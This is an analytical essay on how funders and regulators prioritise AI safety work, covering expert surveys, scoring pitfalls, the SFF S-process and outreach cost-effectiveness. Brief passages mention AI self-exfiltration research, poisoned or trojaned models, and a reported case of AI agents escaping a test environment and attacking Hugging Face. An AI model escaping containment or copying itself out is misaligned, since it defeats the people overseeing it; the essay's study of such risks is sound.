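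Practical testing and monitoring ranked well, and theoretical work on how machine learning functions came near the bottom. The exact ranks are much less certain than this broad pattern. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. The search for hidden abilities had 16 raters, so its rank is more reliable than that of any of the five areas above it. By comparison, every risk in the Delphi study had at least 34 raters.

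The five areas with the least disagreement all concern evaluation, monitoring or detection, and four of them are in the top 15. When an area has only three or four raters, their agreement may be due to chance, but research on evaluation methods had at least 14 raters and the second-lowest variance, so the support for it is unusually solid. Specialists disagreed most about areas that involve building safety mechanisms, and three kinds of hardware or infrastructure security were among the ten most disputed.

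The raters also differed from area to area. If specialists in cyberattack tests rate more generously than those in cryptography, their field will rank higher for that reason alone. Of the 53 raters, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable. This is weak evidence of opportunity, because people who have published in an area presumably thought it worth working on, but O'Brien and colleagues treat it as a strong signal.

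### Important areas that $10 million might not move

O'Brien and colleagues single out the eight areas that score at least one point higher on importance than on tractability. They describe these areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 2.00 |
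| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 1.57 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 1.50 |
| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 1.25 |
| Security of model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 1.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 1.14 |
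| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 1.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 1.00 |

Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, even if its usual answers differ.

Only two areas scored below 3, the neutral answer, so "not tractable" is too strong for most of these areas. The area of understanding how models reason is even among the 15 listed as most promising, although O'Brien and colleagues say that an area needed an average of at least 4 on both questions to be listed.

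They recommend programmes for AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security that last two to five years and cost more than $10 million. That is plausible for work such as securing a supply chain, where a small grant may pay for a plan but not for the equipment. However, they did not ask the specialists what a larger sum would achieve. An area that scores 2.75 at $10 million might score very well at $100 million, or it might score no better.

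### Importance and cost-effectiveness in AI security

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) ranked priorities separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. They interviewed senior figures in AI and cybersecurity, then held a workshop at which 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored the candidate priorities. Seven more experts assessed how difficult each would be to implement. The importance ranking uses the average expert rating. The cost-effectiveness ranking weighs importance against the effort required and the attention the area already receives.

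| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Playbooks for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
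| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems |
| 6 | Public-private security partnerships | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification of security properties | Standard terminology |
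| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for private staff |

Red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a system cannot do certain things.

Only information sharing and the risk management framework for agents appear in both columns. The other 16 priorities appear once. Most of the cost-effective items are documents or collections that a competent team could produce, such as playbooks, standards and a glossary. Many of the important ones require new hardware, solutions to unsolved engineering problems or a government's commitment. A glossary can therefore rank ninth for cost-effectiveness even if nobody considers confused terminology a leading danger.

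The cost-effectiveness column is closer to the marginal return that a funder choosing the next project needs to know. But "cost" here includes organisational complexity and the need for coordination as well as money. Background checks have a much lower cost for a ministry that already has the authority to run them than for a charity, so each organisation should recalculate the ranking with its own costs.

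The two studies agree on confidential computing. The specialists in the 105-area survey rated it 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability, and Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth for importance but outside the ten most cost-effective priorities. Because the studies asked different questions, their agreement is fairly good evidence that the area matters and that a small grant is a poor way to advance it.

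### Commercial interests

*AI Security Priorities* has twelve authors. Three of them, including the lead author, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, evaluations and security audits to AI companies and governments. Two of the three are co-founders who own shares in it. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations, including those on red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, partnerships and standards, match Irregular's services and could expand its market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

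A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which builds tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure links his company to the recommendations on risk management, permissions and formal verification. Together the two companies have a declared interest in at least seven of the 18 priorities.

RAND, the research organisation where four of the authors work, had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. The reviewers first read the full disclosure. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

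This is a serious safeguard, stricter than those in many expert rankings. It protects better against unsupported recommendations than against omissions, because a reviewer can't tell how the workshop would have scored an option nobody proposed. A funder could reasonably accept the ranking of information sharing as it stands, but get a second opinion from someone who doesn't sell audits before spending heavily on audit standards.

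### What goes wrong when people multiply scores

Calculations with ratings treat them as quantities, but rating scales are ordinal. This means that a score of 4 is higher than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as high.

Suppose one area scores 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another scores 3 and 2. Multiplying the scores gives 5 and 6, so the second area ranks higher. But if each point stands for a tenfold difference, the first area is 100 times as important as the second and a tenth as tractable, which makes it ten times as promising. Tenfold steps are plausible for AI risks, since the thresholds of harm in this literature range from 100 deaths to 800 million.

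Averages have the same weakness. If one rater answers 5 and another answers 1, the mean score is 3. But if each point on the scale is a tenfold step, the average of the two underlying quantities would correspond to a score of about 4.7.

If each point on both scales stands for the same constant factor, the two scores should be added. Adding them barely changes the order of the top areas in the 105-area survey, because those areas score highly on both questions. The order can change more if the factors differ. If a point of importance meant a tenfold difference and a point of tractability only a twofold one, understanding how models reason would rise from twelfth place to second among the 15 most promising areas. Access control, which is not among the 15, would overtake research on evaluation methods. Nobody knows the true factors, because the specialists only rated how strongly they agreed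 with a statement.

### Cox's critique

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examined risk matrices, the coloured grids on which organisations plot a hazard's likelihood against its severity. It found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because it puts hazards of very different sizes in the same category.

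A grid can also put hazards in the wrong order. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each at 0.5. A hazard is rated "low" if it is below 0.5 on both, "medium" if it is above 0.5 on one, and "high" if it is above 0.5 on both. The true risk is likelihood times severity. Suppose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, so that more severe hazards are less likely. A hazard with 0.375 on both has a risk of 0.14 and a low rating. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 has a risk of 0.065 and a medium rating. Every medium hazard in the example has a smaller risk than every low one, so an official who followed the ratings would do worse than one who chose at random.

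AI risks may well follow this pattern, since small failures such as false answers happen daily and the worst outcomes would be rare. Cox also concluded that the categories alone are not enough to allocate money well, because they don't show what a countermeasure would cost or how much risk it would remove.

In a second paper, *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009), he showed that even accurate scores can lead to a poor set of projects. Funders usually rank the options and fund them from the top until the money runs out, which can fail when the benefits are uncertain and correlated. In an invented case, a funder can afford two of three projects and needs only one to succeed. Projects A and B each have a 50% chance but depend on the same untested assumption, so they succeed or fail together. Project C has a 40% chance and is independent of the others. Working down the list, the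 funder chooses A and B and has a 50% chance of at least one success. Choosing A and C would raise that chance to 70%.

### The case for simple scores

Simple scoring is defensible because the alternative is often an expert's overall impression. In the classic paper making this argument, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed cases in which people had predicted outcomes such as students' grades. Adding up the relevant measurements with equal weights predicted the outcomes better than the people did, because a formula applies the same standard every time.

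The designers of a scale can also avoid reversals like those in the tenfold example by defining each point as a tenfold step and adding the scores. The totals then give the right order as long as the ratings are accurate. ISO 31010, a companion to the international risk management standard, treats the grid mainly as a screening tool for deciding which risks need a closer look.

Dawes's argument supports scoring areas consistently, but it does not support multiplying the scores and using the products to divide a budget. Researchers could also check the predictions in his cases against outcomes, which they cannot do for AI catastrophes. The survey is most useful for narrowing its 105 areas to 15 or 20 for closer study. To decide how much to give each area, a funder then needs estimates in dollars.

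### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects such estimates through its S-process. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* explains that Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the process, and that the S stands for simulation. Evaluators draw a curve for each application showing the value of each additional dollar. The simplest curve needs only the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators. The software then allocates the budget in small amounts, such as $1,000. Each amount goes to the evaluator whom the funder's curves currently favour, and then to the application that this evaluator's curves currently favour.

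This is the equal-marginal rule in the form of an algorithm. Suppose one evaluator has $500,000 to divide between two groups (all figures are invented). The value of a dollar to group A starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $400,000. For group B it starts at 6 and falls to 0 at $600,000. The first $160,000 goes to A, which brings its value down to 6. After that the software alternates between the groups to keep their values equal. If *x* is A's grant in thousands of dollars, the money runs out when

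10 − *x*/40 = 6 − (500 − *x*)/100

so *x* is about 257. A receives about $257,000 and B about $243,000, and the last dollar to each has a value of about 3.6. A funder who ranked the groups and filled the first before starting on the second would give A $400,000 and B $100,000. By the evaluator's own curves, that would achieve 12% less.

If an evaluator doubles all their values, the result stays the same, because the software compares each person's values only with that person's other values. This avoids the differences between generous and strict raters that affect the 105-area survey. The curves also work for any budget, whereas a score for "$10 million over two years" applies only to that amount.

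The software requires every curve to stay level or fall, so evaluators cannot say that a laboratory would be useless with $300,000 and excellent with $1 million. But new fields and political campaigns may well have returns of that shape.

### When evaluators disagree

Suppose a second evaluator joins, agrees about A and sees no value in B. The funder trusts both equally and lets each direct $250,000. Both give to A until it has $160,000. The second evaluator keeps funding A, which lowers the value of giving it more, so the first puts the rest of their share into B. A ends up with $330,000 and B with $170,000, so one enthusiastic evaluator can get B funded without the other being able to veto it.

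According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was recommended for $1.61 million in 2025, of which $1.56 million came from evaluators in the freedom track and nothing from those in the fairness track. The fund also added an artificial evaluator whose curves averaged the other evaluators' curves, which favours applications with broad support. This artificial evaluator allocated $3.58 million in total, including $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI.

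The process can reward dishonesty. In the invented case, the first evaluator could pretend to see no value in A, leave the second to fund it, and put all $250,000 into B. Each group would then have $250,000, a result worth about 3% more than the honest one by the first evaluator's true curves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as an evaluator in several rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that participants do unusually well at agreeing not to game the system and at excluding anyone who tries. This is a participant's impression of a small group whose members talk to one another, and a larger or more anonymous panel would have less protection.

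### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Every Survival and Flourishing Fund round from the second half of 2022 to 2025 exceeded the fund's advance estimate, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its 2025 results. For 2026, the fund raised its estimate for the three tracks of the main round to between $14 million and $28 million. With curves, the software can allocate a larger budget than planned by continuing down them, whereas a ranked list with fixed grants would need a new evaluation.

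Both funding and applications have grown. In 2021, his first round as an evaluator, Mowshowitz struggled to find applications worth funding. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* reports that by 2025 many good applicants were outgrowing what the round could support. When money was plentiful relative to good applications, evaluators mainly had to judge whether an application was worth funding at all. Now the relative heights of the curves, which are harder to judge, matter more.

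About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if it raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the evaluation because the algorithm counted the outside money they would have to raise. The boost is too large if the outside donors would have given to similar work anyway.

Evaluators in the S-process judge organisations, so the division of money by risk appears only when somebody adds up the grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that biosecurity received about $2.5 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what AI received. The totals don't show whether the evaluators thought biosecurity less valuable or received fewer applications for it. A funder who wanted to use the process to compare domains would also have to ask evaluators for a curve for each domain.

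### Criticisms from participants

An evaluator in the 2026 round published a detailed complaint, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told the evaluator to expect about 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to skim 150 to 200 applications in an hour, about 20 seconds each, and score them for interest. The evaluator thinks they read no application in full, and says that evaluators often relied on AI-written summaries.

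The most serious criticism for anyone copying the method is that some curves did not express what the evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the critic objected. A participant who thought they might be this evaluator replied that the figure made more sense in context, but agreed with the rest of the criticism. The critic suspects that several evaluators also left the settings for matching pledges at their default values. An error like the $1.7 million limit can matter more than a misjudged score, because the software turns it directly into a maximum grant.

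The author also complains that nobody follows an applicant from year to year, that evaluators often do not know what professional grantmakers know about an organisation, and that decisions come five months after the deadline. The author says evaluators pay too little attention to whether Good Ventures would have funded an applicant anyway, which is the displacement problem.

A member of the team that runs the process corrected some of these points. Evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals and could divide the work among themselves. They had more to skim because applications had risen from about 120 in 2025. For urgent cases, the fund had approved more than $8 million in early "speculation grants" in April and May. The team member also argued that a shorter application form would attract more low-effort proposals, which would compete for the evaluators' time.

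The critic guesses that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and still considers the fund clearly beneficial. Neither judgment is based on measured results. Most of the faults are in the software, training and timetable, and the fund could correct them without giving up the curves.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* compares the S-process with the usual alternative, in which a donor chooses a foundation, gives it general directions and leaves the details to its staff. Permanent staff can follow an organisation for years and coordinate with other funders. The S-process leaves the donor with more control and gives minority opinions a better chance of influencing grants. A donor has more reason to use the S-process when several credible advisers disagree than when they know of one grantmaking team with excellent judgment.

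Habryka has since launched Lightcone Commons, which is meant to run a round every three months. Its evaluators receive 2% of the amounts they recommend, according to the announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. That comes to roughly $400,000 on a first round of about $20 million. Payment should make it easier to recruit people who can spend more than a few seconds on each application. But it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend spending money that a funder might do better to keep, so funders should check whether paid evaluators' curves fall to zero later than unpaid evaluators' curves.

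## Comparing outreach with research

An evaluator in the S-process may have to draw one curve for an interpretability laboratory and another for a publicity campaign, although their outputs have no common unit. The laboratory produces methods and papers, while the campaign produces views, letters and perhaps votes. To compare them, a funder has to trace how funding each one would change the probability of a catastrophe.

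### From money to lower risk

Outreach includes recruiting and training researchers, informing the public, persuading policymakers and advising companies. The table shows what has to happen after a funder pays for each.

| Kind of outreach | What has to happen | What people can measure or have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training | Students enrol; some do safety research they would not have done otherwise; the research yields a method; companies use it | Cost and enrolment; careers, if somebody tracks them |
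| Informing the public | People watch or read; they change their minds; the change lasts; they press officials to act; officials do so; companies comply | Viewing time; immediate changes of mind; sometimes letters sent |
| Persuading policymakers | Officials listen; they change position; a law passes; companies comply | Meetings and votes |
| Advising companies | Staff accept the advice; the company improves a safeguard it would have left alone | How often the safeguard fails in tests |

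Nobody has measured how much a better safeguard or an obeyed law lowers the chance of catastrophe, whether it resulted from research or from any kind of outreach.

Advising companies has the shortest causal chain, and a company can test a safeguard before and after taking the advice. But a company that asks for help with a safeguard may have planned to improve it anyway. In lobbying, a legislator's vote is public, but nobody can observe how they would have voted without a briefing.

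### Recruitment, measured in research years

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers to the field, commissioned models of what recruitment achieves. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures the benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. For example, an hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

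QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (working time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still being in AI) d*t*

The integral runs over 60 years. The programme's benefit is the difference between the total with the programme and the total without it.

In the simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting in two years and continuing until year 60. Without the programme, their research would have had no relevance to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average, so the programme produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

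The full models give these results for students, for professionals, and for paying researchers directly:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for selected school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
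| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| PhD student on trojans, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Scientist on trojans, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Trojans are hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI model. The estimate that one scientist working on them can produce 84 QARYs in a year is based on the assumptions that this scientist is ten times as able as the average and that trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying these two factors gives 100, which discounting and a small productivity adjustment reduce to 84.

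In the models, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, mainly because early researchers have more influence on a young field. At that rate, one research year today is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Together with the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, discounting cuts the student results by a factor of 20 to 70 and the professional results by a factor of about 14, which can reverse a choice between the two groups. Someone who thought research became 20% more valuable with each year's delay, because better AI models would be available to study, would value a research year today at less than a quarter of one in eight years.

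Relevance matters even more. The Center for AI Safety says that switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a programme's result a thousandfold. By contrast, large changes to job prospects or fixed costs change the student results by a factor of less than about three. A hypothetical prize in the models resembles the trojans prize but costs $15,000 less and has a topic rated ten times as relevant. Its result is 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, 25 times that of the trojans prize, mostly because of the higher relevance rating.

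The estimate for the social event depends on the same assumption. It implies that an evening at a conference adds about half a QARY per attendee, a figure that surprised one reader who checked the code. The effect is this large because the modellers assume that the event very slightly changes what hundreds of researchers work on for years afterwards. They admit that asking practitioners is not a robust way to estimate this change, and recommend comparing participants' research before and after the event with that of similar people who did not take part. Even if the estimate is right, a funder can't spend millions on conference socials.

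Recruitment is still easier to compare with research than other outreach is. Recruits and directly funded scientists both produce research, so the unknown value of a QARY cancels out. On these figures, stipends achieve twice as much per dollar as funding a scientist directly, but that difference means little when relevance could change either result a thousandfold. QARYs can't be used to compare research with other kinds of outreach, because they don't count the work of politicians or lobbyists.

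### Minutes of video

Public outreach has a different unit. Working with Austin Chen of Manifund in 2025, Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing each channel produces per dollar. His measure is

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m

- *Q*a is the importance of the audience, set at 1 for a random member of the world's population.
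- *Q*f is how well the video conveys an important message, set at 1 for the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber.
- *Q*m is how well the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from −1 to 1.

Abramovitch counted creators' unpaid time as a cost and subtracted advertising revenue from the total. He found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. He estimated that a dollar would buy 10 minutes if spent paying people the average global wage to watch, 8 if spent on YouTube advertising, and 24 if spent on a Super Bowl advertisement, after an adjustment for its mostly American audience. The comparison with the channels is rough because the first two of these estimates aren't adjusted for quality and none of the three includes the cost of making a video.

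Creators disputed the data behind *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* in its EA Forum discussion. Michaël Trazzi's TikTok channel had a score of 18, but he calculated 389 using his own viewing and cost figures. Abramovitch defended his higher cost figure, saying it included unpaid weeks. Miles said the article had overestimated his funding and left out his most-watched videos, and that his true result was therefore 12 to 15 times higher.

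The quality weights are also a matter of opinion. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12, partly because about 50 people he asked all named Miles first. Most were visitors to a San Francisco venue or a local social evening, and he acknowledged that the sample favoured people close to AI safety. He gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall weight of 0.2, but Trazzi thought it deserved 2.7. Abramovitch invites readers to substitute their own weights and does not think his results should cause large shifts in funding.

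A more basic objection is that watching a video does not reduce any risk. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Others argued that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. One of them ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok channel came first with 217, while Miles's had 7. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts after a one-minute clip. A creator added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video, which suggests that such views influence people less. 80,000 Hours gives a similarly wide range for its own videos, estimating that an hour of watching could be worth anything from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour reading its website.

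Counting actions avoids some of these problems. According to Trazzi, a Siliconversations video with 80,000 views led viewers to send about 2,000 emails to their representatives (2.5% of views). A video on a much larger channel, made with the same campaign group, led to far fewer emails. Trazzi thinks the first succeeded because sending the email was the whole point of the video. Counting viewer-minutes would not show that difference, yet funders may already be relying on them. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* justifies a three-month programme for twenty people by pointing out that a dollar buys about 120 viewer-minutes.

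### What messages do to opinion

Experiments can test whether people change their minds, but the recent evidence is thin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

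| Prior familiarity | People | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 |

The pattern suggests that outreach works best on newcomers, though the fall among experts comes from only two people. There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker may want to agree with him. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

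Immediate changes of this size are common. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment in which messages about public policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes, moved the views of over 1,500 Americans by almost 10 percentage points on average. A funder needs to know how much of the change remains when a legislature votes, but Kestin and Soares did not survey their audience again. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles in the press, reports that on average 22% of people who saw its material changed their minds persistently. He multiplies this rate by estimated readership to claim 1.8 million conversions, but concedes that the readership figures may be too high.

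Better designs are feasible. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment, is designed to randomly assign 1,500 people to treatments, with 250 in each main group. Comparing two groups of that size would usually reveal a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one.

The choice of evidence also seems to matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people reacted to messages as they heard them. In July, warnings from the heads of AI companies were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the script described how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious says this had a sizable effect but gives no figures. The rest of the script had also changed, so the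 comparison is only suggestive.

Participants in the first round supported six specific policies, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This result is more useful to campaigners, because a campaign for such a policy may not need to persuade people that AI could kill them.

### Whether opinion changes policy

Public agreement does not guarantee action. In a 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the outcome. It predicts that US policy will favour rapid AI development unless large numbers of people mobilise, because the technology lobby is powerful and the Trump administration is sympathetic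 to it.

If that is right, raising agreement from 70% to 75% may achieve nothing, while persuading a tenth of supporters to base their vote on the issue could achieve a lot. Surveys of belief would not detect this change in voting. None of these experiments tests whether a change in opinion alters a law, which would require comparing similar places with and without a campaign.

### Putting both on one scale

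A project's value is the probability that all its steps succeed, multiplied by the reduction in risk if they do. That probability is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on either a research project or a publicity campaign for a safety law (all figures are invented).

| | Research project | Publicity campaign |
|---|---|---|
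| First step | Produces a working method: 10% | Shifts public opinion: 50% |
| Second step | Companies adopt it: 20% | The shift lasts until the vote: 40% |
| Third step | | The shift changes the result of the vote: *q* |
| Fourth step | | Companies comply: 50% |
| Fall in risk if all steps succeed | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Expected fall in risk | 0.002 points | 0.05 × *q* points |

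The research and the campaign achieve the same amount when *q* is 4%. If *q* is 1%, the research achieves four times as much, and if *q* is 10%, the campaign achieves 2.5 times as much. The earlier four-domain example assumed 0.0030 points per million dollars for policy outreach, which would require a *q* of 6% here.

Better data on the easy steps would hardly help. If an experiment showed that the campaign had a 60% chance of shifting opinion rather than 50%, the break-even value of *q* would fall only from 4% to 3.3%. The funder only needs to judge whether *q* is above or below 4%. If that is unclear, it may be worth paying to find out.

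When *q* is uncertain, the funder should use its average rather than a typical value. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which favours the campaign because the occasional large success outweighs the frequent failures. Using the middle value on a logarithmic scale, 1%, would wrongly favour research.

The number of steps can also bias the result. Someone who divides a campaign into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance will conclude that it has an 11% chance of success, even if the later steps are almost certain once the earlier ones have happened. A project may also reduce risk in several ways, and the funder should add these up. For example, a campaign that fails to pass a law may still recruit researchers.

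### Outreach that makes things worse

A failed research project usually just wastes money, but failed outreach can increase the risk. Suppose *q* is 5% in the example, which makes the campaign's expected benefit 0.0025 points. If the campaign also has a 1% chance of turning one party against a law that would otherwise have passed, the expected loss is 1% × 50% × 0.5, or 0.0025 points, which cancels the benefit.

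Polarisation is a realistic worry, since the first messages that Engagious tested persuaded liberals more than conservatives. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, so a campaign's wording may affect whether the issue becomes partisan. Campaigners can also lose credibility if they predict a disaster by a certain date and it does not happen. That would make later warnings less persuasive, including those from people who never made the prediction.

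Publicity can also draw attention to dangerous capabilities. A video about how AI could help someone make a pathogen informs worried voters, but it may also give an attacker ideas. Abramovitch suggests ignoring the possibility that the audience weight is negative for some viewers. That is reasonable for a general introduction to AI risk, but not for a video about methods of attack, where the harm done by one viewer could exceed the benefit of reaching all the others. Recruitment carries a similar risk, because people who study machine learning on a safety course may go on to make AI more powerful. The Center for AI Safety's examples count research of little relevance to safety as zero, so a recruit who speeds up dangerous work does not reduce the total.

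There is good evidence that warnings about extinction do not distract people from present problems such as bias and misinformation, as some critics have argued they do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, the experiments had over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, and concern about current harms remained high even after dramatic warnings.

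### Which should come first

A safety method reduces risk only if companies use it, and advocates of outreach doubt that companies will do so without public pressure. *Effective AI Outreach* calls outreach the most urgent cause in AI safety because AI is advancing quickly, and argues that safe AI requires a mass movement. Its evidence that opinion is easy to move comes from a pilot study with 100 participants, which is little evidence about how to build a movement. The argument about incentives is stronger, because a law can bind companies that would ignore a research paper and can restrain a race that no single company could safely leave. Public pressure can also build within weeks of an incident, whereas a student recruited into research today may not finish a PhD for eight years.

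The case for doing research first is that a law can only require what engineers know how to do. One of the policies Engagious tested would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. If an AI system could copy itself to other computers, a switch that turned off the original would achieve little. Research also produces evidence that outreach can use, and the focus groups suggest that a documented failure persuades people who are not persuaded by expert warnings. Waiting for better evidence leaves a funder free to campaign later, while a campaign that makes the issue partisan is hard to undo.

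Whether outreach or research comes first should therefore depend on the domain. If a measure already works but companies or governments are not using it, as may be true of screening synthetic DNA orders, another dollar probably does more in outreach. If nobody knows what to require, as with reliably testing AI models for deception, research should come first.

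## How a regulator chooses where to look

A law reduces risk only if companies obey it, so somebody has to check that they do. A regulator with 40 inspectors has much the same problem as a funder with $40 million, and it should send each inspector where a visit would prevent the most harm. But the regulator also has legal duties it cannot drop, it can reduce a risk only by changing what firms do, and firms can often see where it is looking and adapt.

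### Duties a regulator cannot drop

Unlike a funder, a regulator cannot decide to ignore cyberattacks if the law makes it responsible for them. Baldwin and Black (2016) report in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that the Dutch environmental regulator had more than 270 separate legal tasks in the mid-2000s. They add that politicians give regulators new risks to deal with but rarely let them drop old ones.

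Some laws fix how often inspectors must visit. According to *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, could not shift its inspections towards the most dangerous firms until its parent department stopped judging it by its number of inspections. It was also spending about 60% of its inspection resources on investigating accidents. A regulator in that position can apply the equal-marginal rule only to the other 40%.

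Sometimes a regulator lacks the power to act. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, US officials knew that new offshore drilling technologies posed serious environmental risks, but no rules covered them. Hiring another inspector would have achieved little until the rules changed.

Funding and complaints also influence priorities. Environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland are funded by licence fees, and firms in higher risk categories pay more, so a regulator loses income when it decides that a firm has become safer. Ireland's agency treats odours as a priority because many people complain about them.

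Frequent small harms tend to draw regulators' attention away from rare large ones. Inquiries into mining and chemical disasters found that inspectors had concentrated on accidents such as slips and trips, and paid less attention to explosions. Before the Royal Bank of Scotland failed, Britain's financial regulator was busy with firms that had sold customers unsuitable products. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake, because it might receive complaints about chatbots every day but none about a pandemic that has not happened.

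### Risk-based regulation

Many regulators now use a method called risk-based regulation to decide where to send their inspectors. In Britain a government review by Philip Hampton recommended it for all regulators in 2005, and the government later made it a legal duty. The details vary, but Black and Baldwin find the same elements everywhere:

1. The regulator states its objectives, which determine what counts as a risk.
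2. It decides how much risk it will tolerate.
3. It assesses how much harm each firm could do and how likely that is, allowing for the quality of the firm's management and controls.
4. It gives each firm a score or a rank.
5. It uses the scores to assign inspectors and other staff.

Scoring firms by risk is more systematic than visiting whichever firm was last in the news. It also forces the regulator to admit that it will leave some risks alone, which is politically dangerous. If a disaster happens at a firm with a low score, the regulator has to explain why it didn't visit.

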